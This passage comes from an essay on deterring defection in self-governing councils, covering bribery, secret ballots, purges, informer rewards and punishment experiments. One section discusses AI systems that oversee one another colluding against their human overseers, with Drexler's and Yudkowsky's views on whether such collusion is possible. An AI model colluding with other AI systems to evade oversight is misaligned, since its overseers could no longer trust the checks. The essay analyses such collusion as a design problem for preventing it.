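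Dal Bó suggests that bribes of this kind may help explain why interest groups spend so little on politics. In American data he cites, the favors they receive are worth around 10,000 times what they spend. One objection is that such profits should attract rival bribers. Dal Bó concedes that free bribery disappears when several bribers compete, but argues that it can survive if entering the competition costs even a little money.

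Ordinary bribes can be cheap too if the briber spreads them widely. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) found that the cheapest way to be certain of passing a proposal is to offer small bribes publicly to a large majority. Each member accepts because she expects the proposal to pass without her. Our council has the same weakness when its members are guessing whether the others will vote, because nobody then votes once the burden of voting exceeds 1.78. A can raise that burden from 1 to 1.8 by offering each of his four colleagues 0.8 to stay away, for a total of 3.2. Three members who were sure of one another would still vote, which is another reason for bylaws to name who must vote.

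A council can't rely on its size for protection. In Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, larger committees are cheaper for a briber to capture. Requiring a larger majority for the decision the briber wants makes capture more expensive, especially if the members differ from one another.

### Should the vote be secret?

To pay for pivotal votes, A has to know how many colleagues voted against him, and probably which ones. If the council votes by secret ballot and announces only the result, he can still promise B and C money if the motion fails. But then he has to pay them, and the price rises from zero back to 6. It may reach 8 if secrecy spares the voters A's ill will and so removes the whole burden of voting, but that is still less than the 10 he gains. The council should also keep the count secret, because Dal Bó found that a briber who knows it can design nearly free bribes, although they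 are complicated and less reliable.

But secrecy also keeps the other members from punishing B for failing to enforce the rules. Suppose instead that votes are public and each colleague who stays away expects to lose s later. To get three accomplices, A must now pay each at least s − 1, even though no single absence is decisive. If s is 2, the bribes total 3, and a secret ballot would protect better. Public voting protects better when s is above 3. Once s is above 4.33, the bribes exceed A's entire gain.

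Dal Bó reaches a similar conclusion about elections and legislatures. An ordinary voter cares about the outcome and answers to nobody, so his vote should be secret. A legislator answers to constituents who can vote him out for supporting a bad law. If that threat is strong enough, public votes are no cheaper to buy than secret ones, and constituents can remove the corrupt members while keeping the honest ones. The argument fails if constituents are badly informed. It also fails if a government can bribe whole districts with public works, because voters will then approve of their representative selling his vote.

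He also applies the theory to central banks. When he wrote, the European Central Bank and the Bundesbank voted in secret, and their board members represented countries or regions that might press them to favor local interests. The Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the American Federal Reserve were less exposed to such pressure and published their votes. This pattern fits the theory, but five banks are a small sample, and their differences may have other causes.

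A council with nobody above it has no constituents to impose the loss s. Only the other members or their successors can impose it, so public voting protects only a council that expects to have an honest majority again.

### Some majority can always do better

A majority may also defect without any briber. Suppose our council has 100 to divide by majority vote, and each member starts with 20. A, B and C can vote to take 33 each. D and E can then offer C 40 and keep 30 each, and C will accept. A and B, who now have nothing, can offer E 40 and keep 30 each. These offers can go on indefinitely.

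No division puts an end to it. Under any split, the two members with the largest shares have something to take, and the other three can vote to divide it among themselves, which makes all three better off. Economists call the set of divisions that no group can improve on by itself the *core*, and here the core is empty. Dán (2025) notes in *Computational Game Theory* that it is also empty when three members decide by majority. Raising the threshold to four doesn't help our council, since the four poorest members can still take from the richest. A division is safe only if all five must agree, because every member can then veto a new one.

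Dividing the money fairly does not help either. In *The Core*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham consider four parties that control $100 million. The largest party needs only one partner for a majority, while the three small parties must all join together to form one without it. The Shapley value, a standard measure of a fair share, averages what each party adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. It gives the largest party $50 million and each of the others $16.67 million. But the largest party and one small partner can both gain by splitting the money between themselves, $75 million to $25 million.

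*Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), an essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, uses this result to show what ordinary game theory leaves out. If all players act separately, there is always at least one Nash equilibrium, and a game's designer has great freedom to bring about the outcome he wants. If groups can act together, there may be no stable outcome, and majority games are an important example. A proof that no single member gains by defecting therefore gives little assurance to a council whose members can make deals. Buterin has also suggested that the instability of majorities is one reason no political system may ever be fully satisfactory.

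When the core is empty, some majority would always gain from a new deal, but it won't necessarily make one. Its three members have to find one another and agree on their shares. They may also worry that the next majority will make a new deal at their expense.

### Where purges stop

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models this worry. Each member of a group has some power, and any coalition with more than half of the total can get rid of the rest. The winners can't make binding promises, so some of them may purge the others next. A member therefore joins a purge only if he expects to survive the ones that follow.

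Suppose all the members have nearly equal power. A group of two isn't safe, because the slightly stronger member can expel the other. A group of three is safe. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be next, so he refuses. This makes groups of four, five and six unsafe, since three of their members can seize control and then trust one another. A group of seven is safe again, because a purge would take at least four people, and no group of four, five or six would last.

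Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that three-person juntas or councils should be more common than two-person ones. They also find that the most powerful member isn't always among the survivors. Suppose four members have power 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weaker members have 12 of the total 22, so they can expel the strongest. They would be safe afterward, because none of them has half of the remaining power. If two of them joined him instead, he would have more than half of the new group's power and could expel them both.

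Small changes in the rules can reverse these results. For example, if all votes are equal and a tie changes nothing, two members are safe from each other, and the same reasoning gives different answers.

| Members at first | Members left if power differs slightly | Members left if votes are equal and a tie changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
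| 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 |

Our council of five is unsafe either way, but in one case three members expel two, and in the other four expel one. A council could hardly choose its size on this basis, especially since a single death can make a safe number unsafe. The theory is more useful for showing that fear of the next purge can protect people a majority could easily act against.

### When the power to punish is a prize

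A council needs the power to punish, but members may fight over who gets to use it. Li, Roland and Xie (2023), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, modeled this danger in a council made up of a king and several ordinary members. In each period, any ordinary member may challenge the king by force. The winner becomes king, the losers are out of the game, and everyone who fought loses his property. The king can then propose to seize the property of some members. He decides how many, and chance determines which ones. A fixed number of votes from the ordinary members can block the proposal. If it succeeds, the members whose property is seized are also out of the game.

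Members in the model oppose a seizure only if they would be robbed. So if three votes are needed to block it, the king can always rob two people. Say there are four ordinary members, each with property that yields 1 per period and is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. The king keeps half the value of what he seizes, and everyone who fights has the same chance of winning. If all the others fight, a member can expect 2.4 from fighting too and 1.6 from staying out. Staying out is worse because he still has an even chance of losing everything to whoever wins. So everybody fights in every period, although each ordinary member would have 10 if they all kept the peace.

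Patience can make cooperation harder here, though it usually helps in repeated games. Suppose two votes are enough to block a seizure, so the king can rob only one person at a time. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 would then rather stay out even if all the others fight, but at 0.96 he fights, because he cares more about what he could take as king in the future. Li and colleagues show that, under any rule short of unanimity, everybody fights if the members are patient enough. Under unanimity, a single vote can block a seizure, so the throne is worth nothing and nobody wants it.

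The model makes peace especially hard to keep. Members respond only to the present situation, so they can't punish a king for earlier seizures, and a king can't reward the members who stayed out of the fight. Li and colleagues chose these assumptions as a stress test. They claim that rules short of unanimity risk constant fighting, not that such rules always lead to it.

A more important limitation for our purposes is that every seizure in the model is theft. A council also has to punish members who deserve it, which it could never do if the accused had a veto. It can instead reduce the danger by making sure that nobody profits from a punishment. In the example with three blocking votes, a member prefers to stay out of the fight if the king can keep less than about 19% of what he seizes. If a council gave its fines to charity, its members would have less reason to convict an innocent colleague,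 but also less reason to insist on punishing a guilty one.

A separate court that reviews punishments can also keep the peace in the model, but only if the members of the elite are so closely connected that harm to one hurts the others, and enough of the judges have no prospect of ever joining the council. The second condition is needed because a judge who might become king has a reason to preserve the king's powers.

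### Who may change the threshold

A majority that can't punish an innocent member under the existing rules may be able to change the rules. Suppose a punishment takes four votes and an amendment takes three. Three plotters can lower the threshold for punishment to three and then punish the member. Changing a rule should therefore take at least as many votes as the decision it governs.

Entrenching a rule in this way may still fail. Li and colleagues considered what happens if the council can revise its voting rule at the end of each period. If the king makes the proposals and the council doesn't already require unanimity, he proposes a dictatorship. Everyone votes for it because they expect to fight for the throne under the old rule anyway and would rather fight for a bigger prize. If an ordinary member makes the proposals, the council moves to unanimity and stays there. When a council votes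 on extending a power, it should therefore not let the member who would use that power control the agenda.

Dal Bó proposes that members should be able to make a threshold stricter just before a vote. The three neighbors would first decide by secret ballot whether the sale should require unanimity. This ends free bribes, because each neighbor sees that he will lose from the sale unless the stricter rule passes. The developer now has to pay enough neighbors to oppose that rule. If any one neighbor can impose it, she has to pay all three a total of 30. If two must agree, she pays 20, and if all three must agree, only 10. Letting any one member impose unanimity gives everyone a veto, which Dal Bó admits would make most committees useless.

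On our council, the equivalent rule would let any one colleague halt A with a single vote. A would then have to buy off all four colleagues, for a total of 12. This rule could be reasonable for a short halt that does little harm if it is mistaken, but not for a punishment.

### Drawing lots

A council can also draw the judges for a case by lot, so that a defector doesn't know whom to bribe. Suppose A belongs to a larger council and has 14 colleagues, four of whom will hear his case, and three votes are needed to punish him. If he bribes two of the 14 in advance, the chance that both end up on the panel is about 7%. If he bribes four, the chance that at least two do is 31%, but at 3 each the bribes cost more than he can gain.

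This protection depends on A having to pay before the draw. If a few days pass between the draw and the vote, he needs to approach only the people selected. He can also promise each of the 14 a bribe that applies only if that person is on the panel and their absence is decisive. These promises still cost him nothing, so drawing lots does not stop the most dangerous kind of bribe unless the ballot is also secret.

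Drawing panels by lot also can't protect a council in which most members are already disloyal. In a large group, disloyal members hold a majority on 16% of random five-member panels if they make up 30% of the group, and on 68% if they make up 60%.

### Hidden pay and rewards for informers

A bribe is easier to negotiate when the briber knows how much the person being bribed has to lose. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, propose hiding that amount by varying investigators' pay.

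Suppose an inspector has to report on A, who gains 10 by defecting and loses 40 (the 10 he gained plus a punishment of 30) if the inspector reports him. The inspector can file a false report, but half of all false reports are discovered, and he then loses his pay. If everyone knows that his pay is 20, the inspector expects to lose 10 by lying. A would have to offer him more than 10, which is more than A gains by defecting, so the defection wouldn't be worth it.

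The same deterrence can be achieved with lower wages. Suppose that one inspector in four gets 20, the others get nothing, and A can't tell them apart. To be sure of a false report, he must offer more than 10, which uses up his whole gain. If he offers a small bribe, three inspectors in four will take it, but one in four will report him, and the expected loss of 10 cancels his gain. The average pay is 5 instead of 20. Ortner and Chassang calculate the cheapest range of payments, which averages 2.7 in this example. In general, hiding each inspector's pay from the briber saves more than half the wages whenever the loss from a report is at least twice the gain from the crime.

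They compare this with Operation Ampscam in New York, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor couldn't know whether the inspector he met would refuse a bribe.

These savings come from a case in which inspectors care only about money. If they also have scruples of varying strength, A is already unsure what bribe each will accept, and hidden pay can make matters worse when weak scruples are rare and stronger ones increasingly common. Underpaying some inspectors then makes a given bribe more likely to succeed, and overpaying the others doesn't fully make up for it. Ortner and Chassang recommend experimenting with pay on a small scale and moving toward the levels at which inspectors report more crime, as long as nothing else changes. The plan also requires that inspectors be unable to prove what they earn, because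 the lower-paid ones would show A their pay slips.

A council could set such payments at random and hand them out in sealed envelopes. But someone would have to hold the money and dismiss inspectors who lied, and a disloyal majority won't do that.

Rewards for informers make the conspirators afraid of one another. Suppose an accomplice can prove that A is bribing her, and receives R if she does but gives up the bribe. Her evidence is enough to get A punished, and she loses 1 by taking part in the punishment. If she keeps quiet, she loses 4 but keeps the bribe. So A has to pay her at least R + 3 for her silence, and at least 2R + 6 for the silence of both accomplices. Any reward above 2 makes the scheme unprofitable.

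This reward is small, but it raises the same difficulty as the fine, because three disloyal members will not vote to pay someone for exposing them. The members could leave deposits in advance with an outsider, or in a smart contract that pays out automatically when it receives proof. Ethereum can do this because two contradictory signatures are proof in themselves, but proof of a bribe is rarely so clear. If the informer's word is enough, the reward also pays people for lying. Even a sound reward may go to members who break the rules themselves, as it did in Sobkowicz's simulations.

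### Can capable overseers be kept from colluding?

Researchers disagree about whether such measures could work on AI systems that check one another's work. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that collusion among these systems would be fragile if they differed in their training and tasks, had few ways to communicate, and faced decisions that weren't part of a long relationship. Some of them should also gain by exposing faults in others' work. A conspiracy could then succeed only if every system able to reveal it stayed silent.

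The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently capable agents would notice if some outcome was better for all of them than the one their human overseers wanted, and would find a way to reach it. They might not need to talk or build trust, because each could predict the others' actions by reasoning about their code.

Drexler's conditions correspond to remedies discussed above. Poor communication makes it hard to agree on a deal, and agents that never meet again can't punish one another for breaking it. A reward for exposing faults means that agents give up more by staying silent. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when all the overseers can gain together at the expense of somebody outside the group. On our council, D and E lose from A's scheme, so they have good reason to expose it. A group of AI overseers may have no such members unless the designers give some of the systems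 an interest in the honest outcome. Even then, the other systems could offer those systems a share of the gain, and the designers would have to make exposure worth more than that share.

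## Why punishment must be seen to deter

A loyal majority can punish A after he defects, but his colleagues would be better off if he never tried. He decides whether to defect before his colleagues have anything to vote on, so his choice depends on what he expects them to do.

### The would-be defector's calculation

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, set out the standard model of this choice. He saw no need for a special theory of the criminal mind. He assumed that a person commits an offense if he expects more from it than from any other use of his time and money. If the offense brings an income Y, and the courts impose a punishment f with probability p, then its average value to him is

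pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U measures how much he values each outcome.

In this formula the convicted offender pays f but keeps Y. A council that only fines A leaves him in the same position. Write g for his gain, F for the penalty, and q for the probability that his colleagues both detect the defection and vote to punish him. If A simply compares average payoffs, defecting is worth g − qF to him, and he gains nothing by it if

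q ≥ g/F.

If the council also halts him, he has the gain only when he escapes. Defecting is then worth (1 − q)g − qF, and he gains nothing by it if

q ≥ g/(g + F).

If A gains 10 by defecting and the penalty is 30, the probability of punishment, q, must be at least 1/3 to deter him if he keeps the gain when punished, or at least 1/4 if he loses it.

To find q, suppose the colleagues detect a defection 30% of the time, and each of the four then votes against A independently with the same probability.

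| Chance that each colleague votes to punish | Chance that the motion passes | q | A's average payoff if he keeps the gain | A's average payoff if the council halts him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 9% | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 95% | 28% | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| 100% | 100% | 30% | 1.0 | −2.0 |

In the second row, the council deters A only because it halts him. A fine of 30 could not deter him on its own at this rate of detection, because q would be 30%, less than a third, even if all four colleagues were certain to vote. In the first row, even halting him isn't enough. The penalty would have to rise from 30 to 97, and a council with nobody above it may have no way to collect 97 from a member who can leave.

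Becker pointed out that if offenders care only about the average outcome, a state can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing each more harshly. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe penalties with a low chance of conviction. But he also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when penalties are severe, and A's colleagues may hesitate too. If doubling his penalty to 60 makes each of them only 60% likely to vote for it, q falls to 14% and A breaks even by defecting, although a penalty of 30 deterred him.

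### Certainty and severity

Many judges believe that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Becker cited early statistical work on seven serious crimes in the American states, which mostly supported this view, and he inferred that offenders like taking risks. A 10% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of losing 20 both mean an average loss of 10, so only someone who likes taking risks would fear the 50% chance more.

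Halting can explain why doubling the chance of punishment deters more than doubling the penalty, even if defectors have no taste for risk. Suppose A would gain 10 by defecting, but there is a 10% chance, q, that the council takes away his gain and imposes a penalty of 30. Defecting is then worth 6 to A on average. Doubling the penalty lowers this to 3. Doubling q lowers it to 2, because A is then also twice as likely to lose the 10.

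In 2013 the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on deterrence. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the National Institute of Justice's one-page summary of his review, reports that even very harsh punishment is ineffective if criminals see only a slim chance of getting caught. Police deter crime by making criminals more certain that they will be caught, while prison sentences are unlikely to deter future crime. In a passage the Institute quotes, however, Nagin wrote that deterrent effects range "from none to seemingly very large". He later refined his conclusion in *Deterrence*, writing that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of what follows. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) places speed after likelihood and before severity.

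This evidence comes from criminal justice, where the police can hand an offender over to a court. A council can catch A and still lack the three votes to punish A. If each colleague is only 50% likely to vote for punishment, q is 31% even with perfect detection, which is too low to deter A with a fine alone. A council should therefore be careful about applying Nagin's refinement to itself, because members who are caught may face no consequences.

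### What A has to believe

A loyal majority can deter A only if he knows about it, because he acts on his own estimate of q, which may be wrong. If each of his colleagues is 90% likely to vote but he thinks each is 50% likely, he puts q at 9% and defects. On average, both he and his colleagues regret it.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes deterrence as influencing another party's choices by influencing his expectations of how we will behave. A successful threat never has to be carried out, so it works only through those expectations. The target must therefore know about both the threat and the commitment behind it. Schelling observed that, for the same reason, a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home.

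A can learn about q by observing defections, his colleagues' readiness to punish them, or the punishments themselves. If members can inspect each other's dealings, he will expect the others to notice if he defects. From their promises and past votes, he can judge how many would act on it. A completed punishment shows that the council can do everything from finding the evidence to collecting the fine. A council may have only some of these. For example, it may have open accounts but timid members, or members who vote for fines that nobody pays.

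Schelling gave an example of a punishment that nobody could have seen. In 1950 the American agency in charge of the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not worked out how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked whether it had raised or cut a country's aid. Schelling recommended tying threats to visible acts and precise limits. A council cannot see that A intends to sell the shared property, but it can forbid members to approach a buyer without telling the others.

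Threats to defend oneself need little publicity because people already expect them to be carried out. Schelling noted in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody thought Churchill had carefully recalculated before promising to fight on the beaches, because people expect armies to defend their homeland. Threats on behalf of others are harder to believe. If A robs only B and C, he can assume they will be angry, but he may doubt that D will vote with them.

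Surveys of drivers suggest that visible enforcement changes beliefs. According to *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, a systematic review, 61% of respondents in cities with red light cameras thought that a driver who ran a red light was likely to get a ticket, compared with 46% in cities without them. Those in cities with cameras were also more than twice as likely to know somebody who had received such a ticket. The cities may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the cameras caused the difference.

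### How a public punishment creates common knowledge

The other members also need to know that the majority is loyal. As the voting equilibria showed, B has no reason to vote if she expects her colleagues to stay away.

Suppose the council punishes a defector by secret ballot, and the chair tells each member privately that all four votes were in favor. B knows that the others were willing to vote, but she doesn't know that C has heard the same. If she thinks C still expects everyone to stay away, she may stay away from the next vote. If the chair instead announces the count at a meeting, each member hears it and sees the others hear it, so their willingness to vote becomes common knowledge.

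*Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe 1998) argued that people need common knowledge to solve coordination problems, and that this helps explain many customs. For example, people who talk in an inward-facing circle can each see that the others are paying attention. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe 2001) applied the idea to political authority. People are more likely to support an authority if others do, and public ceremonies show them that others do. Postrel's *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* illustrates Chwe's argument with a presidential inauguration, where everyone watching knows that everyone else is watching the same thing.

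Thomas and colleagues (2014) tested the importance of common knowledge in an experiment. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a higher one, which they received only if the partner also chose to work together. More of them chose to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger told both or each found out separately.

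A public hearing can also do harm. If B and C vote to punish A and nobody joins them, everyone learns that the majority won't act, and members who would have voted to punish next time may give up. A council that isn't sure it has the votes has some reason to ask members privately before it calls a public vote.

### Public and private punishment in the laboratory

Xiao and Houser (2011), in *Punish in public*, compared the same punishment carried out in public and in private. Their working paper, *Public Implementation Eliminates Detrimental Effects of Punishment on Human Cooperation* (2006), describes the design. Students played in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds, with 24 students in each version. Each round, every player divided 10 experimental dollars between a private account and a group account. Each dollar in the group account paid 0.5 dollars to each of the four players, so the group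 earned the most if everyone contributed everything, even though any one player could earn more by contributing nothing.

In two versions, a computer monitored half of the rounds at random and punished the lowest contributor. He lost one percent of his earnings for every dollar his contribution fell short of the others' average. In the public version, the other players learned that somebody had lost money and how much, but not who. In the private version, only the punished player learned of it.

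| | No punishment | Private punishment | Public punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution over time | fell from two thirds of the endowment to one third | below the no-punishment level in every round, and one fifth by the end | above the no-punishment level in 26 of 30 rounds |
| How often players contributed everything | 34% | 3% | 27% |

The deterrence condition cannot explain the success of public punishment. If the other three contribute everything, a player who contributes nothing earns 25 instead of 20, so g = 5. The fine F is at most 10% of those earnings, or 2.5, so the probability q would have to be 2, which is impossible. In a fourth version, Xiao and Houser monitored every round but kept the punishment private, and contributions hardly differed from those under private punishment with half the monitoring. Their explanation is that public punishment reminds everyone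 of the norm, including those who only observe the punishment.

This result supports public punishment, but for a different reason than Becker's model does. A council may benefit from announcing even a small penalty if its members already accept the rule. However, each version of the experiment had only six groups. A computer also did the punishing, so no player had to vote against another or risk that player's ill will, and the experiment did not test whether publicity makes members more willing to punish.

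Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) found that the threat of punishment can support cooperation even when people do not see any punishment. In their experiment, players could pay to punish one another after seeing what each had contributed, but learned only after ten rounds whether anyone had punished them. Apparently the players expected punishment without seeing it, perhaps because of their experience outside the laboratory. But ten rounds are a short time, and a council may have to maintain this expectation for years.

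### When there is nothing left to punish

When a council deters every defection, it has no one to punish, so its members do not see whether their colleagues would still vote to punish. Members retire, become friends and grow tired of quarrels, so a member who has seen no recent punishment may doubt that a defector would still be punished. If he were sure that his colleagues never changed, the lack of punishments would not matter, because a year without defections would give him no reason to revise his opinion of them.

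Suppose A's colleagues start out resolute, and each is 90% likely to vote against him. Each year there is a 10% chance that they become timid without anyone noticing, after which each is only 50% likely to do so. After one quiet year, A thinks there is a 90% chance that they are still resolute, and his estimate of q falls from 28.4% to 26.5%. After two quiet years, that chance is 81% and his estimate of q is 24.8%. This is less than a quarter, so A defects, even though his colleagues may not have changed.

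A low number of punishments is hard to interpret even without such changes. According to *When Brute Force Fails*, a research report to the US Department of Justice, very lenient and very severe systems both punish less in total than moderate ones, because few offenders suffer much under a lenient system and few people offend under a severe one.

Publishing votes can restore A's belief, but only once there has been a case. If he thinks his colleagues are 81% likely to be resolute and they then pass a motion against a defector, that probability rises to 93%. If the motion fails, it drops to 24%, so one failure lowers it far more than one success raises it. Publishing the count helps if the vote is unanimous. The probability is 98% after a 4–0 vote but only 83% after a 3–1 vote, because timid colleagues would produce a 3–1 vote nearly as often as resolute ones. But publishing the count also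 makes it easier to offer the nearly free bribes that Dal Bó described.

Such a council could hold a drill on an invented case. The drill would show whether members know the procedure and can find the evidence, but it would show little about their courage, because voting against an imaginary defector makes no enemies. Resolute and timid colleagues would both vote 4–0, so the result would not change A's estimate.

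A test that looks like a real case is more informative than a drill. The council could choose a member by lot to commit a harmless breach on secret instructions, as in Rahman's contract, and reveal the test after the vote. It should announce in advance that it runs such tests, but not when. If the members find three of ten planted breaches, A learns that they detect roughly 30%. But if the council runs tests so often that everyone assumes every case is a test, voting becomes as easy as in a drill and is no longer evidence of resolve.

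The council must also promise in advance to publish failed tests, because A would otherwise assume that a missing result was a failure. An honest report may encourage him to defect, though. If the members detect only 20% of breaches, q cannot exceed 20%, and A would learn from the published figure that he would gain by defecting. Exaggerating the figure is not a reliable solution. *Computer Simulations of Criminal Deterrence* simulated people who form their estimates of the risk partly from one another, and concluded that accurate information about punishment is more likely to deter them than inflated claims. A council with poor results probably has to improve its detection before publicizing it.

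Schelling's remedy was to divide a large threat into a series of small ones. Punishing the first few minor offenses shows that later ones will be punished too. For example, a recipient of foreign aid will more readily believe a threat to cut the aid a little after each small misuse of funds than a threat to end it entirely. A council could likewise punish A for every small sale of shared property. But if he divides his defection into ten equal parts, each colleague loses only 0.4 from each part, while anyone who votes to punish him still loses 1. Voting to punish the first sale is worthwhile only if it prevents several later ones.

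### Concentrating enforcement

Once members stop expecting punishment, a council may lack the capacity to punish them all. In *The dynamics of deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) modeled how enforcement can move a group from an equilibrium with many violations to one with few.

Suppose a council of 20 members notices every defection but has time for only four hearings a month. Each hearing halts and punishes one defector, with the same payoffs as before. If all 20 defect, each has a 20% chance of a hearing. This is below the 25% needed to deter them, so they all continue, and the council punishes four members every month without deterring anyone. If only ten defected, each would face a 40% chance and would want to stop. A single defector would be certain of a hearing, so everyone obeying is also an equilibrium.

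A brief increase in enforcement can move the council from one equilibrium to the other. If it announces six hearings for next month, everyone's risk rises to 30% and nobody gains by defecting. It can then return to four hearings. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kleiman likewise concluded that a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect and that more capacity to punish can result in less punishment.

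If the council cannot hold more hearings, it can concentrate them by announcing that it will hear cases against ten named members first. Their risk rises to 40%, so they stop, which leaves all four hearings for the other ten, who now face the same risk. Basu's tyrant used a similar order of punishment to keep protesters at home. Kleiman and Kilmer call their version dynamic concentration. According to the abstract on Computational Legal Studies, it can move a system from many violations to few with less punishment than random enforcement, especially if warnings come first.

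Some police forces give such warnings directly to likely offenders, an approach called focused deterrence. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review of these programs, quotes two criminologists who thought a deterrent threat "may best be viewed as a form of advertising".

Concentration fails if too many of the first targets ignore the threat. If three of the ten go on defecting whatever happens, they use up three hearings a month, leaving one for the other ten members. Each of those members then faces only a 10% risk and continues to defect. Kleiman and Kilmer's result therefore assumes that potential offenders are sufficiently deterrable. In a divided council, a majority that chooses the order of the list could also put its opponents first, which the council can avoid by drawing lots.

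### What publicity gives away

Publishing punishments also shows members how common defection is. If a council catches and punishes 28% of defectors, 12 punishments in a year suggest about 43 defections. A member may conclude that everyone defects and that the council is too busy to punish him. Xiao and Houser's experiment cannot show how serious this danger is, because players saw every contribution in all versions of the game and so learned nothing new from the punishments about how many people were free-riding.

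Publicity can also expose the members who vote to punish. Andreoni and Gee (2012) cite an experiment in which players' net earnings rose when they could not find out who had punished them, which made revenge practically impossible. Schelling similarly argued that voters who cannot prove how they voted are hard to intimidate. A council can therefore announce the offense and the penalty but keep the ballot secret, though secrecy also protects free-riders.

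Details of how the council caught somebody can teach others to hide better. Suppose A learns from a published case that he can halve the risk of detection by spending 2 on concealment. If his colleagues are resolute, q falls from 28% to 14%, and defecting is worth 2.3 to him after that expense, instead of −1.4. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement research* lists offenders' ingenuity in evading detection among the limits on deterrence in conservation. States face the same problem with alliances. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, cites the argument that they sometimes keep an alliance secret to prevent countermeasures, even though a secret alliance deters less. A council can often avoid this trade-off by publishing how often it inspects and what penalties it imposes, while keeping its methods and dates secret.

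Finally, the members may be seeing something false. Andreoni and Gee also cite an experiment in which players received unreliable signals of what the others had contributed. Adding punishment then lowered both contributions and welfare. The deterrence condition suggests one reason. If the council punishes innocent members with probability w, honesty is worth −wF to A instead of 0, and he is deterred only if

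q(g + F) − wF ≥ g.

With a gain of 10, a penalty of 30 and a q of 28.4%, w can be at most 4.6% if punishment is to deter A. If he sees the council punish innocent members more often than that, he does better by defecting, even though his colleagues are resolute and halt every defection they detect.

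## Experiments on punishment by vote

Economists usually study punishment in the laboratory with the *public-goods game*, which Xiao and Houser also used to compare public with private punishment. Casari and Luini's *Cooperation under alternative punishment institutions* (2009) used a five-player version. In each round, every player got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a group project. Each token contributed paid every player 0.4 tokens, so the group got back 2 tokens but the contributor got only 0.4.

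If all five contribute everything, each ends the round with 100 × 0.4 = 40 tokens. If nobody contributes, each has 20. If A keeps his 20 tokens while the other four contribute theirs, he has 20 + 80 × 0.4 = 52 and each of the others has 32. A therefore gains 12 by defecting, and each of his colleagues loses 8.

The players then see what everyone contributed and can pay to punish one another. Each token a punisher spends takes three from the target. If A's colleagues together spend five tokens on him, he ends with 37, less than the 40 he would have had by contributing. But a selfish player who will not meet A again gains nothing by spending those tokens. If all players were selfish and knew this, nobody would punish and nobody would contribute. Real players often punish, so researchers can test whether a group does better when each member punishes alone or when several must agree.

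### What goes wrong when anyone can punish

In *Covenants with and without a Sword: Self-Governance Is Possible*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied whether people can keep an agreement without an outside authority to enforce it. Their players shared a resource that each could overuse, like a fishery or an irrigation system. The researchers compared groups that could only talk, only punish, or talk once and then punish. Casari and Luini count the study among the first experiments to show that groups cooperate more when members can punish one another.

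But members can also punish people who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public-goods games with 16 groups of participants around the world. Some groups punished only low contributors, while others punished high contributors just as much. This *antisocial punishment* was sometimes strong enough to cancel the gain in cooperation that punishment otherwise brings. It was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. According to *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment*, students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to cooperate, but many students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to punish people who were more generous than themselves.

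Revenge may be one motive for punishing high contributors. Casari and Luini's players targeted the group's highest contributor 1.8% of the time if nobody had punished them in the previous round, 3.8% if somebody had, and 7% if the punishment had been heavy. Those players did not know who had punished them. The damage may be worse when players can retaliate directly. If B spends five tokens punishing A and he spends five punishing her, she loses 20 in total, compared with the 8 she lost from his defection. According to Ambrus and Greiner's *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (2019), Nikiforakis (2008) found that the possibility of retaliation cancels the benefits of allowing punishment. They add that a later experiment found less harm when players had detailed information about who had contributed and who had punished whom.

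### Requiring more than one supporter

If only a few people want to punish generous players, a rule that ignores lone requests should prevent most of this punishment. Casari and Luini tested this with 240 students in Siena. The computer formed new groups of five before every round. For ten rounds nobody could punish. In the next ten, some students could punish alone, while others could punish a group member only if at least two of the other four requested it. A lone request had no effect, and the player who made it paid nothing.

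Students who could punish alone contributed 4.5 of their 20 tokens on average, and those who needed a second supporter contributed 8.5. By the last round, individual punishment had left earnings 20% lower than in the last round without punishment, while the two-supporter rule had raised them by 13%. The rule blocked more than 70% of requests to punish players who had contributed over 15 tokens, but less than 10% of requests to punish players who had contributed nothing. The size of the improvement is uncertain because two of the four sessions with this rule account for the increase in contributions.

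Ambrus and Greiner tested our council's threshold, a majority of three out of four, with 480 students at the University of New South Wales. Groups of five stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, a player either kept 50 points or contributed all of them, which gave everyone in the group 15 points. A player therefore gained 35 points by keeping the 50 rather than contributing them.

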